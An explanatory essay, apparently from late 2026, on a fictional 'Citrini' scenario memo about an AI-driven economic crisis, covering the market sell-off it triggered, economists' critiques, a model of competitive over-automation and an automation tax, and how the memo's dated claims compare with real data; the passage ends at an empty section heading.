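If traders had sold only to get ahead of one another, prices should have bounced back once the selling stopped. Expedia regained much of its loss on Tuesday, but the financial companies in Gong's study recovered very little of theirs over the next two days. So most of the people who sold shares in those companies either believed the shares were worth less or were willing to wait before buying them back.

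### Invented headlines and hindsight

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simple one, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, they described a woman named Linda who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. That can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

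Experts also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates on average. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

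The memo is full of such reasons. The invented headline about Mastercard gives the slowdown to a tenth of a percentage point and carries an exact date. Kevin Warsh appears as chair of the Federal Reserve, with an invented quotation. Citrini also cites its own "January 2027 macro memo", which supposedly warned that investors were making a mistake. The narrator therefore seems to have a record of being right, although that record is also fictional.

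Having the narrator write from 2028 probably helped too. "It should have been clear all along," the narrator remarks early on. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical event turned out think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know do. Citrini's readers knew the crisis was invented, so the effect may be weaker for them. But Lichtenberg called the scenario "scarily plausible" even while labelling it fictional and hypothetical. Muse by Clios also wrote that the imagined hindsight made the crisis feel inevitable.

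The memo's vivid writing seems to explain why so many people read and shared it better than it explains which shares they sold. The companies with the most vivid scenes did not fall furthest. ServiceNow has one of the longest passages, but its real shares fell less than half as far as those of Capital One, which appears once, in a list. ServiceNow's shares had already dropped a long way in the preceding weeks, which may explain some of the difference.

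Krugman put more weight on the mood of the audience. When Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* in 1938, the US economy had just relapsed into a slump and war was approaching in Europe, so Americans were ready to believe bad news. Investors in February 2026 were also nervous, and not only about AI. But the frightened listeners took the invasion for news, whereas most investors knew that the memo was a scenario. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. Reporters may also have exaggerated Citrini's effect in 2026 when they blamed it for an 800-point fall in the Dow.

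### What studies of stories and markets have found

Robert Shiller of Yale gave this field its name in *Narrative Economics* (2017). He borrowed a model from the study of epidemics, in which a story spreads as long as people pass it on faster than others lose interest. Much of his evidence is counts of how often phrases such as "Laffer curve" appeared in newspapers and books. The counts often rise and fall like cases of a disease, but this doesn't show that the stories changed what people did with their money.

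Shiller, William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim later came closer to showing that. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) summarises their paper "Crash Narratives" in *Economic Narratives Shape How Investors Perceive Risks* (2023). The three researchers used language software to learn how journalists wrote in the days after the crashes of 1929 and 1987, then looked for the same kind of storytelling in later news. It became more common around the September 11 attacks, the 2008 crisis and the arrival of COVID-19.

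The day after such articles appeared, more people searched the internet for stock market crashes, and surveyed investors thought one was more likely. Some investors described the market in the articles' language. The articles also tended to precede higher readings of the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices. Since journalists might tell more crash stories when a crash is more likely, the researchers built a second measure from folktales published nearly two centuries ago. With this measure, they found a similar effect on investors' beliefs, which suggests that a story's form matters as well as its facts.

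Citrini's memo fits the pattern because it repeatedly compares its crisis with 2008. But the researchers studied newspaper articles about real events, and OFR reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a single fictional memo should move anyone's beliefs.

Social media may work differently from newspapers. In *The Social Signal* (2024), J. Anthony Cookson and three co-authors compared posts about shares on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha. Users of the three sites tended to discuss the same companies at the same time, but often disagreed about whether to be optimistic. Shares tended to have a good day after optimistic posts and a bad one after heavy discussion. If that pattern had held, shares discussed widely and pessimistically on 23 February should have done badly on Tuesday. Expedia rose instead, but one share's movement on one day is very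 weak evidence against an average pattern.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) suggests that investors had not already been thinking consistently about the memo's main risk. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from January 2016 to December 2025. They made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025. Shen used software to sort them by topic, matched the topics to categories of risk, and measured how strongly each company's shares responded to news in four of these categories.

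If investors dislike a risk they can't avoid by diversifying, they should demand a higher average return on the shares most sensitive to it. Shen found reliable evidence of this only for news about misinformation. Buying the shares most sensitive to that news and selling the least sensitive earned 0.49–0.57% a month after the usual adjustments, or about 6% a year. News about social and economic harm, including job losses, had no reliable effect.

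This supports Citrini's claim that its scenario was relatively unexplored, but only weakly. The category combines job losses with pollution and energy use, which affect different companies, so the effects may cancel out. The label "misinformation" is a little misleading, because news in that category peaked mostly around new AI laws and regulations. The articles also end in December 2025, before the AI scare trade began.

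### The "Citrini effect"

Rupak Ghose, who writes about finance, worried about a "Citrini effect". If a good enough story can take 5% off a large company's share price in a day, other writers will try to produce one with an easily added disclaimer, and some of them will bet against the company first. Short sellers have long published reports attacking companies, but those reports make factual claims that the company can deny, whereas DoorDash can't deny something that will supposedly happen to it in 2027.

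If investors had neglected a real risk, the old prices were too high, and anyone who drew attention to the risk helped other investors, whether with a spreadsheet or a story. This is a good defence of selling by people who thought about the argument and changed their minds, but a much weaker defence of selling by people who were only guessing what others would do. Monday's closing prices reflect both kinds of selling, and nobody can separate their effects.

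The reply also depends on the writer's motives being reasonably clear, and there is little evidence of them here. The memo doesn't disclose what its authors owned or had bet against. Alap Shah runs a fund that can profit from falling shares, but this doesn't show that it had bet against any company in the memo. Citrini's other posts show more about what it was buying. *Atoms vs Bits* favoured suppliers of scarce physical materials over software companies. In April, Citrini told readers that it had been betting since 2023 on companies that supply power-grid equipment, and cited GE Vernova's growing order backlog.

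GE Vernova prospers in the memo, with its turbines sold out until 2040. Citrini's known bets therefore match the scenario, but they would also pay off if AI kept growing without a crisis. They don't show that the firm made money from the falls on 23 February.

Citrini has since treated the episode partly as a joke. In its 5 April introduction to a report from an analyst it had sent to the Strait of Hormuz, it mentioned that it occasionally writes hypothetical scenarios that bring it death threats, though "only *semi*-credible ones".

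## Does the scenario's economics hold up?

Investors could have had good reasons to sell shares in card companies even if the wider crisis in the memo makes no economic sense, and several economists soon argued that it doesn't. Most of the dispute is about spending. In the national accounts, everything a country produces is also somebody's income, because whatever a buyer pays becomes wages, profit, interest, rent or tax. When AI replaces a worker, somebody else receives the worker's former pay. So "ghost GDP" can reduce demand only if the new recipients spend less of that money than the worker did.

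### Following the $30 million

The company in the memo's example cuts its wage bill by $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, and the company can keep the other $15 million as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices.

Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of their pay, or $27 million, and find no other jobs. The effect on demand then depends on the habits of whoever gets the $30 million. These spending rates are only illustrations:

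| Case | AI suppliers' $15m | The other $15m | New spending | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts prices | They spend all of it | Customers spend 90% of what they save | $28.5m | Up $1.5m |
| Owners spend freely | They spend all of it | Owners spend 80% | $27m | None |
| Owners are cautious | They spend 80% | Owners spend 40% | $18m | Down $9m |

Spending here includes investment. An AI supplier that builds a data centre pays builders and electricians, who then have wages to spend. An owner who buys existing shares adds nothing directly to spending, since the money passes to the seller. Machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, as Citrini and Shah joke, but the machines' owners and suppliers do spend.

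Some of that spending would leave the country. If an American AI company buys chips made in Taiwan, the money supports wages there. In the memo, the Taiwanese and Korean economies do very well. US demand could therefore fall even if world demand held up.

In the memo, labour's share of GDP drops by ten points. In the cautious case, the new recipients of that income spend 60 cents of each dollar where workers spent 90, so demand would fall by 3% of GDP. Lost sales also reduce other people's incomes. If each dollar of lost sales cuts other spending by 40 cents, the total fall would be 5% of GDP (3 ÷ 0.6), somewhat more than US GDP fell in the 2007–09 recession. But the memo spreads this shift over four years, in an economy that usually grows by about 2% a year. Labour's actual share also fell by about ten points between 2000 and 2025 without a lasting collapse in demand, although government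 deficits and low interest rates helped sustain demand.

The same calculation casts doubt on the phrase "no natural brake". The rounds of lost spending get smaller (3%, then 1.2%, then about 0.5%), so the loop dies out unless each lost dollar leads to at least another dollar of lost spending. The loop in the memo keeps going mainly because of the assumption that AI will improve fast enough to keep setting off new rounds of layoffs.

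### A boom and a recession at once

Citadel Securities strategist Frank Flight objected in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) that output can't surge while demand collapses. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if GDP rises, at least one of these must rise too.

This is a good objection to ghost GDP as the memo defines it, but it doesn't rule out a recession. Companies that can't sell their products will make fewer of them, so GDP will fall and the accounts will still balance.

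The memo's numbers can be roughly reconciled if output per hour grows by 3% a year. Unemployment was about 4.3% when the memo appeared, so a rise to 10.2% would mean about 6% fewer people in work. Over the 28 months to June 2028, output per hour would rise by about 7%. GDP would then end up close to where it began, so the economy wouldn't be producing a growing amount of output that never reaches anyone.

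Investment is a bigger problem for the memo. In the scenario, the largest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel Securities put real AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion. The scenario therefore has little more investment than in reality, even though companies multiply their AI budgets and most consumers run agents all day. More efficient models could explain part of this. Otherwise, either suppliers would have to build far more capacity, which would support demand, or there would not be enough computing power for AI to replace all the workers laid off.

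### What if everything gets cheaper?

Krugman accepted that the investors and workers hurt by AI would spend less. But he argued that if AI raises productivity, it also lowers prices, so other people's incomes go further and they spend more. He couldn't think of a technology that had caused a financial crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s brought a recession only when it ended.

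Barro argued in *Good Things Are Good* that if competition wipes out DoorDash's profit margin, somebody else must gain, whether customers who pay less, drivers who earn more, or restaurants that keep more of each sale. Albrecht similarly argued in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that ServiceNow's lost revenue is a saving for its customers. He also objected to judging the whole economy by the companies most exposed to AI, since a hospital, for example, can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review.

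*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) turned this argument into a rival memo, also dated 30 June 2028. It keeps many of Citrini's invented headlines, but in its version unemployment is 3.1% and the S&P 500 is above 12,000. In one example, lower commissions save the buyer of a $420,000 house $8,400. Across five million sales a year, buyers save $42 billion, which they spend on purchases such as furniture and renovations.

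However, estate agents lose the same $42 billion. Demand rises only if buyers spend more of that money than the agents would have. The country becomes richer if the agents find other useful work, but whether people like them can find it is the point in dispute. Bloch's figures are as fictional as Citrini's, so they don't make a boom more likely, but they do show that the same opening events could lead to either ending.

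The strongest reply to the argument about prices is that debts such as mortgages don't shrink when prices fall. Suppose a household earns $100,000, pays $30,000 on its mortgage and spends the other $70,000. If its pay and all prices drop by 10%, it has $60,000 left for goods that now cost $63,000. It is poorer even though its pay fell no faster than prices. If its pay drops by 10% but prices drop by 20%, as they do for a household in Bloch's memo, the goods cost $56,000 and the household is better off.

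The effect on people with debts therefore depends on how much faster prices fall than pay. Citrini's product manager loses three-quarters of her earnings, and no likely fall in prices would offset that loss.

Krugman allowed one exception to his argument. AI could cause a recession if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the second half of the memo is about debts like these, first in software companies and then in households.

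Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, also took the financial side more seriously than the rest. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that failing businesses would cause a financial crisis. He complained that Citrini had used no explicit model of the economy, so readers couldn't tell what Citrini was assuming. The crisis in the memo is easier to defend if it is caused by debt than by output that supposedly never circulates.

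### Speed and the price of computing

Citadel Securities argued that companies adopt new technology along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Even if AI can improve itself, businesses still have to reorganise around it, and regulators may slow them down. Speed matters because gradual change gives people time to retire, retrain or move to another industry.

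An S-curve has a steep middle, though, and nobody knows beforehand when the steep part will start or how high the curve will go. The memo covers little more than two years, which could fall entirely within that part. Citrini anticipated the S-curve objection with a joke about Wharton professors who fit a new S-curve to the data every year. The history of earlier technologies is a good reason to expect slower change than in the memo, but we can't use it to predict how many jobs AI will eventually replace.

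The other limit is the cost of computing. If companies replaced workers very quickly, their demand for computing would push up its price. Once computing cost more than the workers, companies would stop replacing them.

This limit is much closer in one of the memo's examples than in the other. In the first, an agent that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, replaces a manager on $180,000, so its price could rise 75-fold before the company lost money. In the second, a company spends an extra $15 million on AI to save $30 million in wages. If AI cost twice as much, the company would pay $110 million either way ($100 million in wages plus $10 million for AI, or $70 million plus $40 million), so layoffs would save nothing.

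Flight (2026) returned to this limit at the end of April in *The Economics of Intelligence*. Agents doing long tasks must keep processing a growing record of instructions and earlier results, so the computing they need rises faster than the length of the task. Flight quoted Uber's chief technology officer as saying that the budget he expected to need was already "blown away". Since 28.5% of the year had passed, Flight calculated that Uber was spending at least about 3.5 times as fast as planned. This suggests that Uber badly underestimated how much AI it would use, but not that the AI cost more than people doing the same work.

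AI may also become much cheaper for any given task, which would remove Flight's limit but weaken another part of the memo. If the company could buy the same AI for $2 million instead of $20 million, the AI suppliers would earn less, and the company would have more room to cut prices. So cheap AI makes both layoffs and lower prices more likely.

Flight also argued that AI might increase the demand for workers. In the nineteenth century, more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many more uses for steam power once it was cheaper, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI lets a programmer do twice as much work, which halves the cost of software. Companies then need 50% more programmers if customers want three times as much software, but 25% fewer if customers want only 1.5 times as much.

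The memo's reply is that earlier inventions created jobs that only people could do, while AI can also do most of the new jobs. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for twenty years. But if customers want three times as much software and AI writes the extra code, demand for computing rises, as in the Jevons paradox, and demand for programmers does not. This makes history less reassuring, but the scenario still depends on AI taking over new work almost as fast as the work appears.

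### Could the government replace the lost spending?

The Federal Reserve would need to raise total spending until other employers started hiring. It wouldn't need to restore the product manager's old job, which, as Citrini points out, interest-rate cuts wouldn't do. If cutting rates to zero wasn't enough, the government could send money to households.

The memo's economy would be well suited to extra government spending. Businesses could produce more than they can sell, so the spending would be less likely than usual to cause inflation. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds has fallen from 4.3% to 3.2%, which makes it cheaper for the government to borrow. In a $30 trillion economy, replacing lost demand worth 3% of GDP would take about $900 billion a year. That's a lot, but the government ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, as the memo itself mentions.

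However, the government might act too late. The crisis in the memo would be harder for Congress to see at first than the 2020 emergency was, because high earners' savings hide it. Taxing the winners may also be difficult, because companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move their wages.

The objection therefore shows only that a government could prevent the slump. The slump remains a tail risk if there is even a small chance that the government fails to do so.

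Citadel Securities argued that a lasting slump would require companies to adopt AI much faster and replace nearly all labour, while computing grew without limit, investment absorbed almost none of the profits and the government did nothing. A permanent collapse may require all of that. But US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without anything close to that much automation, so a recession like the one in the memo would require much less.

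### Officials, economists and the Engels' pause

Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said on the Tuesday after the memo appeared that he didn't expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. He called AI "a tool" that would not replace human beings, but admitted that he hadn't read the memo "deeply", Rennison reported. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, thought the memo depended more on narrative and emotion than on evidence, but said it could still turn out to be right.

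Lichtenberg counted the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong among the critics who leaned towards Citadel Securities' view. But Armstrong also looked for arguments on the other side. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, wrote to him about the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described conditions at the time. Allen told Armstrong that he thought the US and Britain had been in another one since the early 1970s.

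The Engels' pause supports the memo's claim that economic growth can bypass workers, and for much longer than two years. It gives less support to the claim that demand would then collapse. Britain's economy kept growing during the pause, and factory owners put much of their profit into mills and machinery. If AI companies and their investors did the same, workers could do badly for decades without the crash that Citrini describes.

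### Why companies might automate too much

If everyone can see that layoffs destroy customers, why wouldn't companies hold back? Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cited the memo and built a mathematical model to answer this. It is the strongest formal support for part of Citrini's argument. In the model, identical companies sell the same product, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Four quantities determine the result:

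- s is what a company saves by automating one task, meaning the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is how much the industry loses in sales for each automated task, because the displaced worker has less to spend.
- k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. When a company has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs k × α.
- N is the number of companies.

When a company automates one more task, it saves s and pays k × α to make the AI work. The industry loses ℓ in sales, but the loss is spread over all N companies, so the one that laid off the worker loses only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the next task no longer pays:

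s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If the companies could decide together, they would count the whole loss, because every dollar of it falls on one of them. Their total profit is highest at:

α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose the wage is 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = 1 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. With ten companies and k equal to 1, each company automates 0.70 − 0.35/10, or 66.5% of its tasks. They would all make more profit if each automated 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%.

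The formulas also show what happens with fewer or more competitors:

| Number of companies | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per task, as a share of the wage | Workers' income, if 100 before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53 |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51 |

With ten companies, competition destroys about four-fifths of the profit they could have gained from AI. Workers also lose far more than they need to. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Competition usually helps customers by forcing companies to cut costs, but here it makes each company care less about the demand it destroys.

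Discussing the problem wouldn't help the companies either. Each company's best choice is 66.5% automation whatever the others do, so if nine held back, the tenth would still gain by automating more. An agreement among five of the ten would bring those five down only to 52.5%, and each would still have an incentive to break it.

If fitting AI to a task costs nothing (k is zero), the model becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose automating a task saves a company 0.30 but reduces the ten companies' combined sales by 0.50. The company that automates bears only 0.05 of that loss, so each company automates every task. Once all ten have done so, each saves 0.30 per task but loses 0.50 in sales.

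### A trap, but not a spiral

The model explains why companies might knowingly automate too much, but it doesn't reproduce the memo's displacement spiral. Its companies choose how much to automate only once, and their choice doesn't depend on their sales. In the memo, falling sales push companies to buy still more AI. A rational company wouldn't wait for sales to fall, because it would already have automated every task that saved it money. Real managers may well put off layoffs until then, but the memo's spiral depends on that extra assumption.

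The model doesn't produce a crash either. It has no banks, mortgages or private credit, and total output stays the same however many workers the companies replace. When demand falls, the price drops until customers buy everything. If the price in the example started at 1, just enough to cover wages, it would fall by about 23%. Workers would lose about 47% of their income, so the lower price would make up for only part of their loss. The model measures everyone's gains and losses in money, which leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this omission when they consider more productive AI, but it applies to the basic model too.

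The spending assumptions also make a large loss of demand more likely. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profit in the industry. None of the money spent on AI suppliers or on fitting AI to each task returns to the industry either. In the memo's example, this would mean ignoring what happens to the $30 million after the workers lose it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because its layoffs also reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but money that leaves one industry can also be spent in another. A model of the whole economy would have to count both effects and could produce a larger or smaller loss. They describe the trap as a weakness in how competition works, not as evidence that a crisis has begun. One sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs normally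 raises profits.

### Changes to the model, and an automation tax

The researchers tested several ways out of the trap. As critics of the memo would expect, the problem shrinks when owners spend some of their profit in the industry. If fitting AI to tasks costs nothing, the lost demand disappears once owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profit there (half, in the example). With the example's costs, though, the ten companies would still automate 63.6% of their tasks, down from 66.5%.

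Falling wages also reduce over-automation, because they make replacing a worker less worthwhile, but they end it only when people earn little more than the AI costs. Better AI makes over-automation worse, because each company tries to produce more than its rivals and take some of their customers. When all of them produce more, none gains market share. Customers still get more goods for their money, so better AI could leave people better off overall.

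A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help people who lost their jobs but would not change how many tasks companies automate, because it adds the same amount to a company's sales whether or not the company lays anyone off. It could make over-automation slightly worse by raising profits and attracting more companies into the industry. A tax on profits would not change the number of layoffs either, because the number that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little, but even if they received all the profits, the companies in the example would still automate 63.6% of tasks.

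Retraining does more, because it reduces ℓ itself. If displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, companies would not reduce demand by replacing them.

In the basic model, only a tax on each automated task solves the problem completely. The tax should equal the loss that a company imposes on its rivals, ℓ × (1 − 1/N). In the example, that is 0.315, or nearly a third of a worker's wage. Each company would then stop automating at 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later.

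This tax is narrower than the one on AI computing in the memo's "Transition Economy Act", which would also fall on uses of AI that replace nobody, such as a new service that was previously too expensive to offer. But a computing tax would be easier to collect, because purchases of computing are easier to count than tasks that people used to do. Either tax might push companies to move the work abroad, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges to prevent this.

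The right tax also depends on what happens to the workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative. Companies would then automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to their rivals, and the formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, since people who lost their jobs in earlier upheavals usually suffered large and lasting pay cuts.

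## How do the scenario's dated claims compare with events so far?

In February, critics could only argue about whether the memo's economics might work. By early December 2026, its first dates had arrived. Citrini Research set much of the boom, and the first signs of trouble, in the last quarter of the year:

| In the memo | Date in the memo | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 nears 8,000 | October 2026 | Record close of about 7,823 on 6 October |
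| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 | October 2026 | The Nasdaq Composite closed at about 27,600 on 6 October |
| US job openings fall below 5.5 million | October 2026 | 7.74 million in October |
| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14% | October 2026 | Growth in contracted work was 20.5%, with 18.5% forecast for the next quarter |
| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff, and its shares fall 18% | October 2026 | Its shares fell more than 24% at one point, after a small profit miss and the slower forecast |
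| Indeed's job postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting | November–December 2026 | Official job openings in finance and professional services rose in October |
| The ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% towards 3.2% | Late 2026 | 5.02% on 4 December |

Citrini Research presented a fall in job openings below 5.5 million in October as something like what could happen on the way to a crisis, not as a forecast, so a missed date doesn't refute the scenario. But the dates do set an order and a speed, so a reader can check whether each step is following from the one before. If AI keeps improving and companies still keep their staff, this counts against the scenario's link between better AI and job cuts. We would learn nothing about that link from the same job figures if AI had stopped improving.

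How much should a miss count? Suppose an investor gives the scenario a 5% chance. She thinks that if it were on schedule, there would be a 20% chance of seeing as many job openings as there were in October, and that otherwise the chance would be 80%. After seeing the figure, she should lower her estimate to:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 1.3%

If she has in mind a slower version of the story, with a 50% chance of this many openings at this stage, her estimate drops only to 3.2%. The misses are therefore strong evidence against the memo's timetable but much weaker evidence against its argument.

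### The share prices that matched

The S&P 500 came within about 2% of the scenario's 8,000, with a final close of 7,822 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) gives a figure about four points lower, probably a preliminary close. The Nasdaq Composite was 8% below the scenario's 30,000, but Citrini may have meant the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies, which was above 31,000 the same day.

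This is weak evidence for the memo. Anyone who expected the AI boom to continue would have guessed something similar in February, when the S&P 500 was at about 6,900. Citrini's critics didn't dispute the boom, only what came after it in the scenario.

The timing of the peak is a stranger coincidence. In the memo, the S&P 500 never regains its October 2026 high. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that the real index had fallen more than 10% from its 6 October record by 20 November. On 4 December it was still 7% below the record. But the shares that fell most show that investors were selling for a very different reason from the one in the memo.

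ServiceNow looks like a direct hit at first. The company reported its results on 28 October, and its shares fell more than 18% in after-hours trading, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026). Eighteen per cent is the figure in Citrini's invented headline. During the next day's trading the fall passed 24%, according to another Chinese outlet, 钛媒体, in *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. (24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Drops 9% After Q3 Results* (2026) gives a much smaller number because it measures from that morning's opening price, by which time most of the fall had happened.)

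ServiceNow's business was in better shape than in the memo. Revenue rose 20.5%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the company had raised its target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion. Adjusted profit was $1.00 a share, below the $1.02 analysts had expected. 钛媒体 attributed the shortfall mainly to lower interest income and the debt ServiceNow took on to buy Armis, a security company. Its explanation did not include staff cuts.

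ServiceNow's forecast is closer to the memo. The company expected growth in contracted work (revenue customers have committed to for the next twelve months) to slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. Citrini's drop was larger, from 23% to 14%, but it was for new contracts, which is a more sensitive measure. A two-point slowdown in the total can reflect a much larger one in new business. Suppose a company's contracted work grows by 20.5% one year, from 100 to 120.5, and by 18.5% the next, to about 142.8. It adds 20.5 in the first year and 22.3 in the second, so its additions grow by only 9%. They would have grown by 20.5% if the total had kept growing at its earlier rate.

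Investors seem to have taken the forecast as news about software in general, since Workday fell more than 6% that day and Salesforce more than 4%. So the memo was roughly right about how nervous investors would be, but wrong, or at least early, about customers leaving.

### Why bond yields went the other way

The scenario's clearest miss is on bond yields. In the memo, bond investors see before anyone else that households will spend less, and the ten-year yield drops by more than a percentage point in four months. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that the actual yield was 5.02% on 4 December and that investors put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise the following week at about 95%.

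The Fed was fighting inflation, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran less than a week after the memo appeared, and oil had since traded between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel. Citrini's scenario includes no war or oil shock, so the yield is a poor test of AI's effect on spending. It does suggest that any spending lost to AI so far was too small to outweigh the upward pressure on prices.

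High yields also weaken one objection to the memo, that the government could cheaply replace the lost spending. With yields at 5% and prices rising by 3.7% a year, Congress would find it harder to agree on a $900 billion programme, although a slump would lower both yields and inflation.

### Few layoffs, but not much hiring

Citadel Securities disputed the memo in February, Lichtenberg reported at the time, noting that Indeed's postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". Both findings described a period before most of the memo's events, so they could show only that the spiral had not started yet.

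That still hadn't happened nine months later. Job openings in October were the highest since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that employers had added 162,000 openings in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings elsewhere must have fallen. Citrini imagined the reverse, with white-collar openings collapsing while construction, healthcare and the trades held steady. One month's figures can easily mislead, and these don't separate out software, but they clearly don't fit the memo's scenario. Employers were also laying off only about 1% of workers a month, close to the lowest rate on record.

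The memo puts the number of unemployed people per job opening at about 1.7 in October. With 5.5 million openings, that makes about 9.35 million unemployed, or about 5.4% of the labour force. In November, the actual figure was 6.9 million unemployed, or 4.0% of the labour force, with about 0.9 unemployed people per opening.

The job market is weaker than the low unemployment rate suggests. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reported that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month, and that the Labor Department had also lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that unemployment fell only because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. The unemployment rate would not count any people who stopped looking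 for work because of AI. But even if all one million had stayed in the workforce without finding a job, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

Rainey also reports that hourly pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%. Real wages therefore fell, which does match Citrini's scenario for 2026. Expensive fuel is a more likely cause than AI for at least most of the gap between pay and price growth.

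The best evidence for the memo's scenario is a shortfall in white-collar jobs. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

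AI can't be the whole cause of the decline, which began in early 2023, long before AI agents could do much office work. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued. The fall is small by the memo's standards. Citrini counts half of all workers as white-collar, and a drop of 700,000 over three and a half years is less than 1% of that group.

Several research teams have looked for AI's effect on young workers, who should feel a hiring slowdown first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found a similar but milder pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen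 more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the drop. The American and French comparisons partly allow for this by measuring exposed jobs against others. But they can't rule out that exposed industries, such as software, were cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

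Even if AI explains the whole gap, the people affected are not the high earners whose layoffs the memo's argument depends on. A 23-year-old who can't get a first office job has a real problem, but she wasn't buying many cars and holidays, and she has no mortgage to default on. The damage could spread to older workers later.

Unemployment could still reach the memo's headline figure of 10.2% by June 2028, but it would have to rise by 6.2 points in 19 months. It rose by five points in the 18 months to October 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

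### AI agents are ahead of schedule

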